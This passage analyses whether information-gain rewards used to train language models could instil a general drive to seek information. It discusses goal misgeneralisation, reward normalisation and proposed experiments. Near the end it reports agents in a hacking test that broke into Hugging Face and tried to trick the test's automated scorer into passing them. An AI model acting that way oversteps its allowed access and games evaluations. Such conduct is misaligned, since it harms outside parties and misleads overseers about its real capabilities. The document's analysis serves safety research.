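Amayuelas and colleagues cite this work as showing that the method succeeds only when actions don't change the environment. But the theorem only rules out a reward that is exactly right in every changing environment, and a slightly biased reward might still train useful exploration. Nobody has shown that it does, though, and agents that edit files or book flights work in such environments. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that large language models often depart from correct Bayesian prediction, which would make the models' progress a less reliable reward.

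### How training could create a drive

The case for a trained drive is that these rewards reinforce seeking information separately from using it, and that the tendency may spread beyond the questions the trainer had in mind. ASIG gives 1 bit of reward for a question that splits the hypotheses evenly, whether or not the model goes on to win. Huang and colleagues' reward for uncovering hidden instructions never depended on the finished document.

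Orseau and colleagues have already described agents with only this drive. Their ideal "knowledge-seeking agents" are rewarded only for what they observe or learn. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses two of them. An entropy-seeking agent tries to receive unpredictable observations, while an information-seeking agent tries to find out which environment it is in. The two are equivalent when the environment has no randomness, and both then learn to behave optimally by their own standards. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes how a rich enough noise generator can stop an entropy-seeking agent from exploring anything else.

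*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents can focus entirely on exploration, whereas an ordinary agent has to balance exploring against using what it knows. Knowledge-seeking agents would use knowledge only to get more of it, so an assistant like this might research a trip indefinitely and never book it.

But these agents are defined mathematically, and their drive is part of the definition. They show that knowledge can be an agent's only goal, and what would follow if it were. Whether training a language model would produce a similar drive is a separate question. The model no longer receives the reward when people use it, so any drive would have to persist as a disposition in its weights.

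Research on goal misgeneralisation describes how this could happen. The term refers to agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in video-game agents by slightly modifying the environments they had trained in. The problem can arise when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training and therefore earn the same reward.

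20 Questions has this weakness more than most tasks, because winning the game and removing uncertainty require nearly the same moves. A model that had learned to pursue either goal would earn about the same reward. The difference would appear only later, for example when a user makes a request that leaves many unimportant details unstated but needs no clarification.

More varied training reduced the problem in the 2021 experiments, but the tasks have to vary in a way that separates gathering information from succeeding. PAPRIKA's ten kinds of task differ a lot but don't do this, because all of them hide something the agent needs to find. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ways of choosing training environments in simple grid worlds. Training on randomly chosen worlds led agents to learn the wrong goal, while methods that chose worlds where the agent fell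 far short of the best possible result were more robust. For a question-asking agent, such a method should select requests that are already complete but on which the agent wastes turns.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, where an agent pursues the wrong goal, from incompetence in a new situation. An agent that asks about a clear request may have failed to notice that it was clear, so a pointless question doesn't prove that the agent has the wrong goal. It would be showing something like a drive only if it recognised that the request was clear and asked anyway. Counting its questions can't distinguish the two cases.

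### Reasons to doubt that a drive would form

Most belief-change rewards concern one named unknown, such as the identity of a hidden animal. Once a model is sure that the animal is an otter, further questions can earn little reward. A model that learned only what this reward encourages would then stop asking. To acquire a general drive, it would have to generalise from finding out this one thing to finding out anything at all, which the reward does not encourage.

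Trainers also usually keep the information reward small or add penalties. ΔBelief-RL gave the reward a small weight and penalised extra turns, and CDE capped its bonus and removed it during training.

A small weight doesn't always mean a small influence, though. In CIGAsk, Li and colleagues multiply the information gain from each question by 0.3. Their code then takes each of these rewards, subtracts their average over the group of attempts, and divides by their spread. The division largely cancels the 0.3, because multiplying the rewards by 0.3 also multiplies their spread by 0.3.

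Subtracting the average does more to prevent a drive. The information credit for all the questions in a group of attempts at the same request then adds up to zero, with better questions gaining credit and worse ones losing it. The model learns which questions are better, but this part of the reward doesn't directly favour asking over answering. ΔBelief-RL's turn-by-turn comparison works similarly, and every turn in its games is a question anyway. However, a model trained only on such games never practises choosing not to ask.

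The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained for customer service is a harder case, because information gain was its only reward and it had no penalty for extra turns. Training still made it ask far fewer questions, probably because the reward concerned one customer's request and the simulated customer gave no useful answers to vague questions.

These arguments are weaker for rewards for breadth. Huang and colleagues gave credit for uncovering any hidden sentence, with no penalty for asking. Ye and colleagues rewarded agents for covering as much of an environment as possible, with no question to answer. If information rewards create a drive, these seem more likely to do so than a reward for identifying one animal. Ye and colleagues' best agents also trained on ordinary tasks, which should teach them to use what they find.

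### What the existing tests can show

No published experiment seems to train the same model with and without an information-gain reward and then check whether the reward makes it seek information that no task needs. CIGAsk's comparison of its rewards comes closest, because the test included clear requests. Without the bonus for recognising ambiguity, adding the information-gain reward barely changed how often the model asked about clear requests. This is weak evidence against a drive, because that model seldom asked about ambiguous requests either.

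With the ambiguity bonus, adding information gain raised the rate of asking questions by about 9 percentage points on clear requests and 11 points on ambiguous ones, so the gap between the two hardly changed. The model asked more often in general but was no worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, which makes the rise on clear requests weaker evidence of an emerging drive. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so the rise could also be due to chance.

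Training a model to clarify can also leave it asking too little. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training made models' questions more useful, but that the models asked too few when they could decide how many to ask.

Giving an agent no task could test for a drive more directly, but the prompts in such experiments often supply a task anyway. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied GPT-5, o3 and two Claude models. Its prompt said they could do what they wanted, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration". An agent that explores after reading this may only be following instructions. The same is true of Ye and colleagues' agents, whose prompt asked them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible.

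The small Qwen3 model that Nachkov and colleagues observed is a rough baseline. It explored its files only when its prompt encouraged it to. When left to set its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking numbers, all common exercises in training data. At least in this informal test, the model showed no drive that an information-gain reward could have strengthened.

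*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) measures curiosity without telling the model to explore. It gives the model a plain statement, such as that football matches in Brazil come with unique social rituals, and annotators check whether the reply contains a real request for information. This test would be easy to run before and after information-gain training. However, the model loses nothing by asking a follow-up question, and it may have learned to ask one as a form of politeness. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users engaged more richly after models asked curiosity-oriented questions, so training a chatbot to be engaging might also produce such questions. That paper uses "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and makes no claim about an inner state.

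Even persistent and risky information-seeking can serve a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, more than by stealing answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But they wanted this information to trick the scorer into passing them, often on tasks that were impossible to solve, so the behaviour isn't evidence of a drive to learn for its own sake. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report gives no grounds for linking the behaviour to an information-gain reward.

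A direct test would have to rule out these other explanations. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the information-gain reward and one without, and give both some complete requests. Each copy would have access to information irrelevant to the request, such as a folder of someone else's notes, and would receive a small reward penalty each time it looked. The prompt wouldn't mention exploring, and a separate check would confirm that both copies could tell the requests were complete. If only the copy trained with the information-gain reward kept looking despite the penalty, that would be good evidence of a drive, and raising the penalty until it stopped would measure how strong the drive was.
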